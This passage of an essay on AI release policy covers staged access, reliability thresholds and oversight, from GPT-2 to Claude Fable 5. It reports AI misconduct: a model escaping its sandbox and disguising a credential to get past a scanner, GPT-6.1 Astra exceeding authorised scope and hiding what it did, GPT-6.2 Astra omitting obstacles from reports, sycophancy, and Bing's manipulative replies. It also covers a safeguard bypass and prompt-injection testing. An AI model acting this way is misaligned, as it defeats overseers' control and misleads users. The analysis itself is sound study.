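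Training on human rankings of answers taught ChatGPT to refuse many offensive requests and question some false premises. In an example from the launch post, a user asks about Christopher Columbus's arrival in the United States in 2015. InstructGPT answered that Columbus was very excited to be there, while ChatGPT pointed out that he had died in 1506. A VentureBeat reporter who had been dismayed by Galactica's antisemitic output asked ChatGPT for antisemitic jokes and was pleased to find safeguards. But people who rank answers can reward a false one that sounds right. The training helps explain why ChatGPT produced fewer shocking screenshots, but it is a weaker explanation for why users forgave its factual errors.

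For those, how each company presented its tool probably mattered more. Meta had advertised a tool that would supply scientific references, and an invented reference is useless. OpenAI promised a conversation, and many early users wanted a poem, a joke or some code, which they could judge for themselves. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told Heaven that a search engine must behave very differently from "a playful chatbot", and that a single factual error had become a big issue for Google and Microsoft.

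OpenAI also benefited from having no public record comparable to Meta's. Andrew Ng had observed that people judged Galactica partly by Meta's record with social media. Chen said that his parents had never heard of OpenAI before ChatGPT.

Microsoft's Bing chatbot, released soon after ChatGPT, had a much rougher reception even though it used a newer OpenAI model. Bing came from a giant company and was part of a search engine, which suggests that framing and reputation protected ChatGPT at least as much as its training did. However, the comparison is imperfect because Bing also behaved worse.

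### Bing and the complaints from India

In February 2023 Microsoft opened a preview of the new Bing to a limited set of users. The chatbot soon argued with some of them and tried to persuade a *New York Times* columnist to leave his marriage, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing*. After the first week, Microsoft said that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model and that it sometimes copied users' tone. The company then limited sessions to five questions, as Tech Wire Asia reported in *Why is Microsoft limiting Bing chatbot to only five questions per session?*

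Microsoft presented this as iterative deployment. In *The new Bing & Edge*, it said that building such a product "can't be done solely in the lab" and thanked the people who had held two-hour conversations with the chatbot.

But users had already reported the problem. On 23 November 2022, someone in India wrote on Microsoft's support forum that a Microsoft chatbot named Sydney had told them "you are irrelevant and doomed", according to Fortune (2023). Sydney told another user, who had asked how to give feedback, that it was "perfect and superior" and did not change in response to feedback, according to The Irish Times' *Microsoft was tuning AI for months to fix disturbing responses* (2023). The support representative who replied on the forum seemed not to know what the chatbot was and asked whether the complaint was about Bing. *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot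 'Sydney'* (Matsakis, 2023) also reports that after the February launch, Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge, first tweeted that there had been "literally zero negative feedback of this type", then acknowledged that his team had missed some cases.

Microsoft replied that Sydney was an older chat feature based on earlier models, so the complaints may not have concerned the model it launched in February. Still, the complaints described the same kind of behaviour more than two months before it made headlines. OpenAI had also warned Microsoft against rushing the new model into Bing without further training, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Engadget summarises. At the 2026 trial, former OpenAI employee Rosie Campbell testified that Microsoft had used a version of GPT-4 in Bing in India before OpenAI's safety board had evaluated it. She did not think that model was very dangerous,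 but she wanted OpenAI to get used to following its own procedures.

Bing is therefore weak evidence that only a large release can expose a model's faults. A small trial had already exposed this one, and a tester at Microsoft could have found it by typing sixteen questions in a row. The February preview added journalists, whose articles the company could not overlook as it had overlooked the complaints on the forum. Such publicity does get faults fixed, but Microsoft could have learned the same thing much more easily by reading those complaints.

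Microsoft reported that 71% of ratings for Bing's AI-written answers were positive. Those ratings would not have revealed a fault that mostly appears in very long chats, because such a fault barely affects the overall figure.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

OpenAI ran into a worse version of this problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model then powering ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It praised users too readily, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of how this happened.

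The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that reward the model during training. People tend to give a thumbs-up to an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Before launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, and the results were generally good. It also ran an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users given the new version with other people's. Those given the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to each new model in what the company calls "vibe checks", said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about its tone and style.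 Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests required for launch measured it.

OpenAI then put the numbers ahead of the testers' unease and launched because users had responded well. It later said this was "the wrong call".

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. This supports the case for hosted access, because OpenAI could not have recalled a downloaded model, but it gives less support to the case for learning from users. The A/B test had already put the model in front of real people and still gave the wrong answer, since users may reward flattery, and collecting ten times as many ratings would have made OpenAI more confident in that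 answer.

The full release added a few people who looked critically at the model's responses. Chen said on the podcast that a small fraction of "power users" had flagged the problem and that many ordinary users had not noticed it. OpenAI's own testers had sensed something similar beforehand.

Willison (2025) thought the biggest error was to let automated tests and the A/B results overrule the testers. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, was more sympathetic, pointing out that strange models are common during development and that testers can talk themselves into thinking a model is good or bad. It is hard to stop a launch over a vague feeling when hundreds of other signals look fine. But such a feeling is a good reason to postpone a launch for a week while somebody finds out what the testers have noticed and writes a test for it. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that this update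 was urgent.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and announce even subtle updates. It also promised to treat faults of behaviour, including hallucination, as possible grounds for blocking a launch, even if it could not measure them precisely and the A/B tests looked good. Until then, it had used its hallucination tests more to track progress than to decide whether to release a model. The change partly fills the gap left by its *Preparedness Framework*, though OpenAI still set no limit on errors.

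One of OpenAI's lessons did depend on public use. The company said it had come to recognise how many people asked ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common a year earlier. Laboratory tests measure how a model answers the questions testers think of, so a company can't learn from them that its customers have started to confide in a writing assistant, or that flattery has therefore become more dangerous.

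### Users as test subjects

One can object that a developer who learns from users' bad experiences is experimenting on people without paying or asking them. The complaint about pay is fairly weak, since ChatGPT was free at launch and people evidently found it worth their time. But OpenAI also gained a great deal, including conversations it could use for further training.

Consent is a more serious matter, and the cases differ. Someone who tried ChatGPT in November 2022 could read that it was a research preview with known faults, and could stop using it without losing anything. In April 2025, OpenAI changed the model's personality without announcing it. People were by then using an established service, some of them every day, and could hardly agree to a trial they did not know about. The users in India seem to have been no better informed, if even Microsoft's support staff could not identify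 the chatbot.

OpenAI wrote in its post-mortem that sycophancy can affect mental health and emotional dependence. A university psychologist who wanted to test such an effect on people in distress would generally need their informed consent and an ethics committee's approval. Companies constantly adjust their software without asking users, which is reasonable for minor changes such as a new button. When a change could affect people in distress in these ways, the company should probably at least notify them.

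OpenAI responded by planning an optional "alpha" phase for some updates, in which volunteers try the new version first. This is an improvement, but the volunteers are likely to be enthusiasts, and people in crisis are unlikely to sign up. Some effects will still appear only after general release. The company can at least announce the change and let people keep the old version for a while, though neither measure helps third parties, who don't choose which version is used.

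### Failures found before any release

Laboratory tests have become harder to trust since ChatGPT's launch. Some recent models write in their reasoning that they may be in a test. If a model behaves better in what looks like a test, good results will overstate how safely it behaves with users, and more tests of the same kind will not correct the error. That makes it more important to observe models in real use.

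Companies can also learn from internal use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model that could pursue a task for very long periods, which the company had first given to a limited number of employees. The model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its user had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but the contest's instructions said to submit them on GitHub. After searching for an hour, the model found a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it off the internet, and submitted its results publicly. Earlier models had given up when they met such a barrier.

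In another task the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions. When a scanner blocked it for using a login credential, it split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them later. Its output openly described this as a way to get past the scanner. OpenAI's existing tests had not captured such behaviour. The company suspended access, built new tests from the incidents and added a monitor that examines a whole series of actions instead of each one separately. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier tasks, the monitor caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged those it missed to be minor. OpenAI then gave employees limited access again.

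OpenAI says that this experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". It did, if the term includes use by a company's own staff, but it weakens the stronger claim that a developer must open a model to the public to discover what its tests missed. The experience also shows that internal use can affect outsiders. OpenAI quickly withdrew the GitHub submission, but other contestants had already seen it and used its method in their own entries.

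Employees are most useful for finding faults that appear in their own work, such as long programming tasks. They would probably not have discovered the trade in medical spam, and they know too much about language models to show how a trusting newcomer will use one. To learn that, a developer needs people from outside the company, and it has to choose them with some care unless it is willing to let everyone in.

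## The case for holding a model back until it is reliable

A developer that learns from public use learns partly from mistakes that have already harmed somebody. In many other industries, manufacturers must find serious faults before they sell a product. Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science at City St George's, University of London, compared AI agents to cars in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, published in September 2026 after OpenAI cancelled a model. Baronchelli said nobody would ask whether a carmaker should release a vehicle "knowing that its brakes sometimes fail", and questioned why the standard should be different for an AI agent, which carries out tasks as well as answering questions.

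### Fitness for the advertised use

A company that advertises a product for some purpose invites people to rely on it, and it knows much more than its customers about how often the product fails. It should therefore have good evidence that the product works before offering it. Meta invited scientists to ask Galactica for references, and Michael Black essentially complained that it could not supply them. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promises "professional outputs that match industry standards". On the product-safety view, OpenAI should be able to show that the outputs meet those standards.

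A warning does not satisfy this duty if the developer could have fixed the fault. Safety engineers generally remove a hazard where they can, guard against it where they can't, and warn people about any danger that remains. It makes sense to warn that a saw can cut fingers, because any saw that cuts wood will do that, but a manufacturer should fasten the blade properly rather than warn that it may fly off. Hallucination is somewhere between these two hazards, because no developer has eliminated it but developers can reduce it, and some kinds are easy to catch. Meta could have had a program look up each of Galactica's references and flag those that matched nothing. If Emily Bender is right that the fault is inherent in language models, the same reasoning leads to the stricter conclusion that companies shouldn't advertise them for factual work at all.

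The argument is stronger because a model's errors can also harm third parties, who never see the warning. Users can accept the risk of errors only for themselves, just as a driver can't accept a car's risks on behalf of pedestrians who did not choose it.

Baronchelli's comparison fits agents better than chatbots. Someone who asks a chatbot for a letter can read it before posting it, whereas an agent may send the letter itself. The user then depends on the agent's account of what it did. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford told the Science Media Centre that without an accurate account, effective oversight becomes much harder. Suppose an agent deletes some files and falsely reports that it backed them up first. Telling the user to check important results is of little help, because the report indicates that nothing is wrong.

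### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI withheld a model for faults of this kind in September 2026. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October to power ChatGPT and the company's coding tool, Codex. On Monday 28 September, OpenAI confirmed a *Wall Street Journal* report that it had dropped the plan (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). Its annual developer conference was due to open the next day (AFP, *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns*, 2026).

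OpenAI's own researchers had raised the concerns during internal testing, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). The model would have been a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, released less than four weeks earlier, especially at handling tasks without human help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". Jain said it had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, according to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026).

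One evaluation tested whether GPT-6.1 Astra stayed within what its user had authorised. The model used outside tools and services and took actions beyond its assignment without asking permission. The other tested whether it reported its actions accurately. According to Gangwar, it showed "higher levels of deception" and tried to hide what it had or had not done.

Jain linked the unauthorised behaviour to the model's greater persistence in completing tasks, which OpenAI wanted, and said the company had to balance the two, according to Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. The link is plausible. An agent that gives up at the first obstacle is useless for long jobs, but a persistent agent may treat a missing permission as another obstacle and look for a way round it. As Barez said, asking a system to achieve a goal does not permit it to take every action that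 might help.

OpenAI justified holding the model back by its failures to follow instructions and report honestly, not by any new ability to design weapons or break into networks. After the flattering GPT-4o update of 2025, the company had promised to treat behavioural faults as possible grounds for blocking a launch, and it evidently did so in this case. It also acted on a decline in two evaluations even though the model had improved in other ways.

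The critics welcomed the decision, but Barez said such choices should not rest solely on a company's voluntary process and asked for independent oversight. Denis Newman-Griffis, who works on AI in health at the University of Sheffield, wanted governments to set enforceable limits and thought slowing AI development was not the point. Baronchelli wanted to slow deployment until developers had dealt with the risks, while research continued. He acknowledged that the information OpenAI had released did not show how likely this model was to cause harm.

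### How OpenAI approved GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI cancelled one model but continued with others. Its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 26 October, covers GPT-6.1 Terra and has a section on avoiding deceptive interactions with users. On 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra for paying ChatGPT users, organisations and outside developers, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026).

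The formal part of the approval concerned dangerous capabilities. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which OpenAI rated the model Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical threats. The model was also the first OpenAI had released with a High rating for self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet. None of these ratings measures whether an agent tells its user the truth about a finished job.

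OpenAI assessed that with separate tests of alignment, which is how far a model behaves as its developers intend. GPT-6.2 Astra and its cheaper companion, GPT-6.2 Sol, performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most of these tests, but both were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. For instance, an agent might say it had moved a company's records to a new system without mentioning that some would not open. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception", apparently its name for this fault.

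OpenAI stopped one model partly because it reported its actions less accurately than its predecessor, and seven weeks later released another that was also worse in one aspect of reporting. The decisions may be consistent, because the stopped model, GPT-6.1 Astra, had also done worse on authorised scope, and leaving out an obstacle can be less serious than claiming to have done something that wasn't done. But a customer cannot work out from Jain's statement or the summary of the later tests how much worse a model's reports must become before OpenAI holds it back.

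In practice, developers seem to decide whether a model is good enough to release largely by comparing it with the previous one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) had also compared that model with an earlier one, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra was flagged roughly half as often for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. Running the same tasks on both models is a sensible check because it shows fairly clearly whether the newer one is worse, but it cannot show that either is good enough. Mowshowitz thought GPT-6 Astra already "pretty misaligned", and argued that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, since models' tasks are becoming harder and the tests more misleading. Small declines can also accumulate. If a company let each new model make 5% more errors than the last, the tenth would make about 63% more than the model it started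 from.

### Objections to a reliability requirement

Unlike brakes, a language model has many uses, and people ask the same one to write poems, debug software and explain a rash. A developer cannot show that a model is fit for every possible use, but it can test the uses it advertises and those it knows to be common. Before 2025 OpenAI could perhaps say that it had not expected so many people to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, but it can't say so now. (The law has its own rules about which uses a developer must foresee.) The developer also has alternatives to withholding the whole model. If the model fails at one use, the company can remove that feature or stop promoting it. Meta, for example, could have opened Galactica to the public without the citation tool. The product-safety view is therefore much less drastic than "wait until it is reliable" suggests.

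A harder objection is that no error rate is zero. Carmakers sell cars even though brakes occasionally fail. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email in the hope that an agent will obey them. According to its system card, the model resisted 99.79% of the attacks in one set of tests, up from 96.23%. At that rate, an agent that met 1,000 such attacks would still obey about two. Someone must decide whether that is acceptable, which depends on what the agent can access.

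The objection is sound against a demand for perfection, but not against a demand that developers state a limit and show that they have met it. Showing this can take a lot of testing. Suppose a developer wants to claim that an agent makes a certain serious error in fewer than one task in 10,000. Even if the developer sees no errors, it needs about 30,000 independent tasks to be 95% confident, because an agent with exactly that error rate would have about a 5% chance of completing them all without making the error. In general, the number of error-free tasks needed for this confidence is about three divided by the error rate. The tasks must also resemble real use, and the model must behave in the test as it would elsewhere. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising tests, which makes that last condition less certain. OpenAI also cautioned in the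 GPT-6 Astra card that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

Withholding a model also has drawbacks, though people sometimes exaggerate them. While OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, its customers could still use GPT-6 Astra, so all they missed for seven weeks was the newer model's improvements. The loss is greater when nothing similar is available, or when the older model is more dangerous in some other respect.

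Making a model more cautious can also make it less useful. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, quotes a complaint from Theo Browne, an early tester. Browne had asked GPT-6.2 Astra to make a new level for a video game. Two hours later, it had stopped to ask which of two obscurely named files another part of the system should use, a question he could not answer. This is one anecdote, and there is no evidence that the model behaved this way because of the September cancellation. Still, tests should count needless questions as well as unauthorised actions, because a user who receives too many questions may simply approve everything, so that asking permission no longer protects anyone.

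Finally, a rival may release a similar model anyway, and if customers switch to it, holding back prevents less harm than the developer hoped. That is a good argument for a rule that binds every company, which is roughly what Newman-Griffis wants, but a poor defence for releasing an unfit model, since any carmaker with a careless competitor could say the same.

### Choosing a threshold

A usable reliability standard would start by naming a specific task. "Answers legal questions" is too broad, because a model may explain a common rule well and still invent the deadline for an unusual appeal. The task should also match how people will use the product. Baronchelli notes that groups of interacting agents can behave in ways that testing each agent alone does not predict, and that the size of the group can change the outcome. A company that sells an agent able to direct many others should therefore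 test them together.

The standard then has to combine an error rate, a measure of how bad the errors are, and a comparison with what people would otherwise do. Suppose people want to know the deadline for appealing a tax bill. In this invented example, after any checking they do, they end up with the wrong date 8% of the time with a search engine, 3% with a chatbot and 1% with a professional adviser, who charges $150. The expected cost of each option is the chance of a wrong date multiplied by the cost of missing the deadline, plus any fee.

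| Cost of missing the deadline | Search engine | Chatbot | Adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $80 | $30 | $160 |
| $50,000 | $4,000 | $1,500 | $650 |

The chatbot is the best choice for the small bill, and the adviser is the best choice for the large one. They are equally good when missing the deadline would cost $7,500. The chatbot's accuracy is the same throughout, so its error rate alone is not enough to judge whether it is fit for the task. But for someone who can't afford an adviser, the chatbot is still better than the search engine when $50,000 is at stake, and probably better than no help.

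The right comparison for a model depends on what its users would have done without it, and developers should find this out instead of assuming it. A free chatbot could help people who would otherwise have guessed, but it could also draw others away from better advice they would have paid for. A developer could reasonably let the model answer in both cases and have it recommend an adviser when the stakes are high, as long as people follow the recommendation.

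An average error rate also doesn't fully reflect how serious the errors are. One model may give the same wrong deadline to everyone who asks, whereas a thousand human advisers would tend to make different mistakes. Irreversible errors, such as deleting the only copy of a file, should have a stricter limit than those a user can correct quickly.

The table assumes that the person who saves the adviser's fee also suffers from a wrong answer. But if an agent saves a landlord time and wrongly reports that a tenant has not paid, the tenant may lose their home. Adding up the benefits and harms would let many small savings for landlords outweigh serious harm to tenants, who never agreed to the exchange. A fairer minimum would require the agent to treat tenants no worse than a competent person doing the same job would, however much time it saves. Compensation could repair some of the remaining harm,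 but it does not justify a higher error rate, because many tenants would never learn what had gone wrong.

OpenAI advertises GPT-6.2 Astra's work as matching industry standards, so the model should be compared with a competent professional rather than with GPT-6 Astra. Independent experts could give a sample of real jobs to both the model and experienced people, then count how often each left a known obstacle out of the final report. OpenAI would publish the pass mark before anyone saw the results.

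## The case for widening access in stages, and who should control the stages

Staged release is a middle course between keeping a model private and opening it to everyone. The developer gives a small group access first and lets more people in as evidence comes in. It has to choose the first users, decide what to monitor, and say what evidence would justify the next stage. It also needs to be able to stop or go back if the evidence is bad. OpenAI made the procedure well known in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that is weak by today's standards. Anthropic followed a version of it in 2026 with a model that could find and exploit security flaws better than all but the most skilled people.

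### GPT-2 and the charge of publicity

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters and the new ability to continue a prompt with several coherent paragraphs. In KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), a former OpenAI intern remembered searching a chatbot's output in 2016 for one plausible sentence, and was shocked to see GPT-2 produce a whole story about English-speaking unicorns.

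OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse, or to impersonate others. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explains that the company therefore withheld the full model, the training data and the training code, and published only a version about a twelfth of the size. OpenAI called this an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today".

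OpenAI introduced its plan for stages in May, when it released a 355-million-parameter version and began sharing the larger ones with selected partners. It released a 774-million-parameter version in August and the full model in November. To decide when to widen access, it considered four factors, without setting a threshold for any of them: how easily people could get coherent text from each size, how soon others would build the same thing, what misuse it could see, and the demand for good uses.

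The partners did produce evidence. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The three larger versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91, and OpenAI cited the small difference between the last two as a reason to release the full model. But when each model is judged only against its predecessor, small increases can add up unnoticed. A team at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism.

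OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, and concluded that this was not good enough to use alone. In August OpenAI had estimated that a working system would need 99.9% accuracy or more, because most text is written by people. Suppose that a machine wrote 1,000 of the 100,000 posts on a website, and that the detector classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It will flag 950 machine-written posts and 4,950 human ones. At 99.9% accuracy, it would flag 999 machine-written posts and 99 human ones.

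Critics, including François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, called the whole exercise a publicity stunt, according to VentureBeat. OpenAI had briefed selected journalists under embargo, The Next Web reported, so a batch of articles about an AI too dangerous to release appeared on the same day. The digital rights group EFF objected that OpenAI had hinted at dangers without giving evidence for them. Many machine learning researchers also disliked the break with academic openness, but people working on AI policy mostly approved, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

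Outsiders can't settle the charge, since a sincere warning and a clever advertisement would have looked much the same. But the publicity had a drawback. OpenAI monitored online forums for signs of misuse and found people discussing it, though none who had written any code. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) attributes this discussion, which had declined by the middle of May, to the media attention that followed the announcement.

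Withholding the model did not keep the technology from capable people for long. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, planned to publish a copy in defiance of OpenAI, but changed his mind after talking to the company and other researchers. Vanya Cohen, a recent master's graduate of Brown University, did publish one. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Cohen said that withholding slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because models like GPT-2 were the best tools for recognising their own output. In the same article Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, said the stages had not been particularly useful for a model so easy to copy, but might set a useful precedent. That seems about right. OpenAI was also releasing parameters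 at each stage, so it could cancel the next release but could not withdraw the earlier ones.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

Anthropic could point to a much more concrete danger when it announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the operating system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching it.

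Anthropic first gave the model to organisations that could fix such flaws. Eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, got it at launch, along with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and promised a public report within 90 days. It said it would not offer models this capable to everyone until it had safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs, which it would first try on a less dangerous model. This condition is clearer than anything OpenAI set for GPT-2, but Anthropic alone would judge whether it had been met.

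Anthropic decided within about two months that it had sufficient safeguards. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reported that the company invited roughly 150 more organisations at the start of June. On 9 June it launched two versions of one new model: Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, for the vetted partners, and Claude Fable 5 for the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) remarked on how quickly the company had moved from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to releasing a model publicly.

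Fable 5 has classifiers that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy its abilities into a competing model. When a classifier flags a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Anthropic tells the user. Anthropic said this happened in under 5% of sessions on average. It admitted that the classifiers would sometimes catch harmless requests, and that most questions about biology and chemistry would go to the weaker model for now. It wanted to release Fable 5 as soon as it safely could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards".

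The evidence that the safeguards worked was fairly good but incomplete. Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, and they found none in more than 1,000 hours. However, the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one during brief testing.

Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on both models. It had learned that researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's partners, had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the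 next day.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) maintains that the bypass exposed no special capability. It says that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts more harmless programming work. If Anthropic's account is right, its customers lost the model for nearly three weeks, and some of its usefulness afterwards, over something they could have done with other tools. But the government had to act before anyone had run those comparisons, and Anthropic has a stake in the results.

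The episode does show that a developer can reverse a stage of hosted access within hours. Since then Anthropic has continued to offer both restricted and public access. In October it introduced three levels of access for security professionals, who can apply for the level that suits their work. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, only vetted organisations can use the latest version, while the public gets the same underlying model as Fable 5.2.

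### What the delay cost and what it bought

*I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports an October exchange in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the company's record against a critic. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had had Mythos-class models since February and had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by keeping them from general use until June. His estimate is vague, and he had a reason to make the sacrifice sound large. Ordinary testing would have taken some of those four months anyway. Still, Anthropic must have given up something by selling its best model to only a few dozen organisations when it could have sold it to everyone.

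It is harder to say whether the danger justified this. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, from DeepLearning.AI, compared the launch to OpenAI's handling of GPT-2, because Anthropic had also promoted safety worries while withholding the model. Anthropic offered more evidence than OpenAI had. It published technical details of some flaws that developers had already fixed, and cryptographic fingerprints of many others, which will let it prove later that it knew the details.

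According to Anthropic, the model worked without human guidance to find nearly all of the repaired flaws and to work out how to exploit many of them. Defenders mostly need to find flaws, while attackers must also exploit them, so the model's ability to exploit flaws is the better reason for keeping it from the public. But this is the company's own account, and a selection of repaired flaws cannot show how many of the remaining thousands an attacker could have used.

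A common objection to staged release is that rivals soon match whatever a company withholds. In this case, Anthropic itself said in October, about six months after the Mythos announcement, that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting flaws.

The objection would be decisive if the restriction were meant to keep the ability out of circulation for good, but a restriction meant to give defenders a head start should be judged by how they use it. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that they fix 20% of the remaining dangerous flaws each month. After four months, about 41% are left. If they fix only 5% a month, about 81% are left and the delay has achieved little. The share of flaws that software companies had repaired by June is therefore better evidence of whether the restriction is working than the thousands of flaws the model found. A repaired flaw stays repaired even after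 every rival has caught up, whereas the detection research done during OpenAI's head start with GPT-2 did not produce a reliable detector.

Amodei's strategy limits how often Anthropic can delay a release for long. He argues that the company can raise standards across the industry by building AI responsibly, but only if it is at the frontier. Each long delay reduces the lead that the strategy depends on.

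### Who gets in first

Releasing a model in stages gives some organisations an advantage over others. Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, all of which could already afford good security teams, were among the first to use Mythos Preview. Small software firms had to wait. Once the free credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, more than twice what Fable 5 later cost.

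The best reply is that some advantages extend beyond the chosen partners. When Microsoft or the Linux Foundation repairs a flaw, everyone who uses its software benefits, including small firms. Anthropic also gave $4 million to organisations that support open-source security. These wider benefits justify choosing the maintainers of widely used software, but they are a much weaker reason to choose a bank. If JPMorganChase, another launch partner, finds a flaw in its own systems, that makes its customers safer but not its competitors' customers.

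Restricting access also hinders outside researchers. VentureBeat noted in 2019 that without the full GPT-2 model, other scientists could not fully verify OpenAI's results. When a biologist uses Fable 5 today, a weaker model may answer the questions that matter most to their work. In response, Anthropic has let security teams and life scientists apply for fuller access. That helps people with a recognised employer and a conventional project, but it is more awkward for someone who wants to show that Anthropic's safeguards are poor, because they must ask Anthropic for permission.

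OpenAI's partnerships had the same weakness. Its partners could study the full GPT-2 only after signing a legal agreement with the company, and negotiating the terms took a long time. Nothing suggests that Cornell or Middlebury softened their findings, but readers would have more reason to trust such research if someone other than the developer had chosen the researchers.

### What the law requires before release

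The main laws in force let the company decide whether to release a general-purpose model. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer must publish a report on such a model by the time it releases the model. A developer with revenue over $500 million a year must also include in the report a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, and must publish a general framework for managing those risks. It does not have to involve outside evaluators or wait for the state to respond before releasing the model.

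The European Union's AI Act goes further. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross this threshold. It must also test the model, assess and reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The developer again needs no permission to release the model, but the Commission can later demand that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall it, and can impose fines. Neither law limits how often a chatbot may state falsehoods.

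US federal policy on staged access is voluntary on paper. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told officials to design a scheme under which developers can give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to be covered. The government also helps choose the partners, which would partly answer the complaint that companies decide who gains an advantage. The order also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. It states that nothing in the scheme authorises mandatory licensing.

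Trump signed the order on 2 June. Ten days later the government used export controls, which were designed to keep technology from foreigners, to take Fable 5 off the market. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called this an escalation in the use of such controls. The US government can therefore already stop a release, but it has no published standard for doing so and gives the developer little warning. Anthropic responded by asking for regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers, with a "durable, transparent process".

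### Proposals to give an outside body the decision

Several proposals would create such a process. They differ mainly in how much evidence the outside body would need before it could act.

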